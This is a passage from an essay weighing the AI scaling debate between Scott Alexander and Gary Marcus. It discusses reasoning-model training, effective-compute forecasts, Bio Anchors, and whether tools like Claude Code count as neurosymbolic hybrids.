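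Much of that further training was reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the right ones more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Reasoning models also spend more computing power on each answer.

Whether these methods count as scaling depends on the definition. Gwern's essay on GPT-3 was about larger networks learning from more data, and by that standard the methods are partly new. But they also improve with more computing power, and the underlying network is still much like GPT-3's.

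Many forecasters avoid the question by using "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, a model trained with it is counted as using ten times as much. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten uses this measure to argue that AI is on track to have 1,000 to 10,000 times more effective compute by the end of the decade, and so should improve by about as much as it did in the previous three years. The measure may be useful for forecasting progress, but it can't help decide between Alexander and Marcus, because it counts every new method as scale.

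Forecasts based on brain size have a similar problem. Alexander's "irresponsible" comparison of GPT-3 with the brain, in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, was a rough version of Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to match human abilities and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Such a calculation depends on a guess about how fast methods will improve, and a small error in that rate, compounded over decades, can shift the predicted date by many years.

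### Are today's systems the hybrids Marcus wanted?

Marcus thinks the recent progress vindicates him. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, made up largely of the if-then rules that AI researchers used long before neural networks took over. He wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with symbol manipulation. He had already made the same argument about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

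The usual reply is that these systems are still trained networks, which learned from data when to run a program, how to write it and how to interpret the result. Marcus had answered a version of this argument in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, writing that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." He argued that whether a system uses symbols is a separate question from how it came to use them.

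Marcus is right about the definition, but it is so broad that GPT-3 connected to a calculator would qualify, which makes his forecast easy to satisfy. One of his readers, who agreed with him, pointed out that OpenAI had surrounded GPT-3 with simple text-matching rules to catch bad output. If language models have had symbolic code around them almost from the start, its presence can't by itself explain why they have improved. The model matters too, since GPT-2 would get very little done inside Claude Code.

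ARC Prize's results for Astra help separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. The software made a very large difference, as Marcus would expect, though managing a model's input isn't the same as giving it rules for reasoning. But ARC Prize treats the standard score as the fair comparison between models, and the steep rise in that score since March came mainly from the models.

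Marcus regards hybrids as only the starting point of the plan he set out in 2020. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he called Claude Code impressive but said it makes plenty of mistakes and people still can't trust it. His December 2022 forecast also said that trustworthy general AI would come from systems with more built-in knowledge. A trained network with a code interpreter attached doesn't fit that description. The change of focus he predicted could still come by 2032, and the verdict of historians by 2043.
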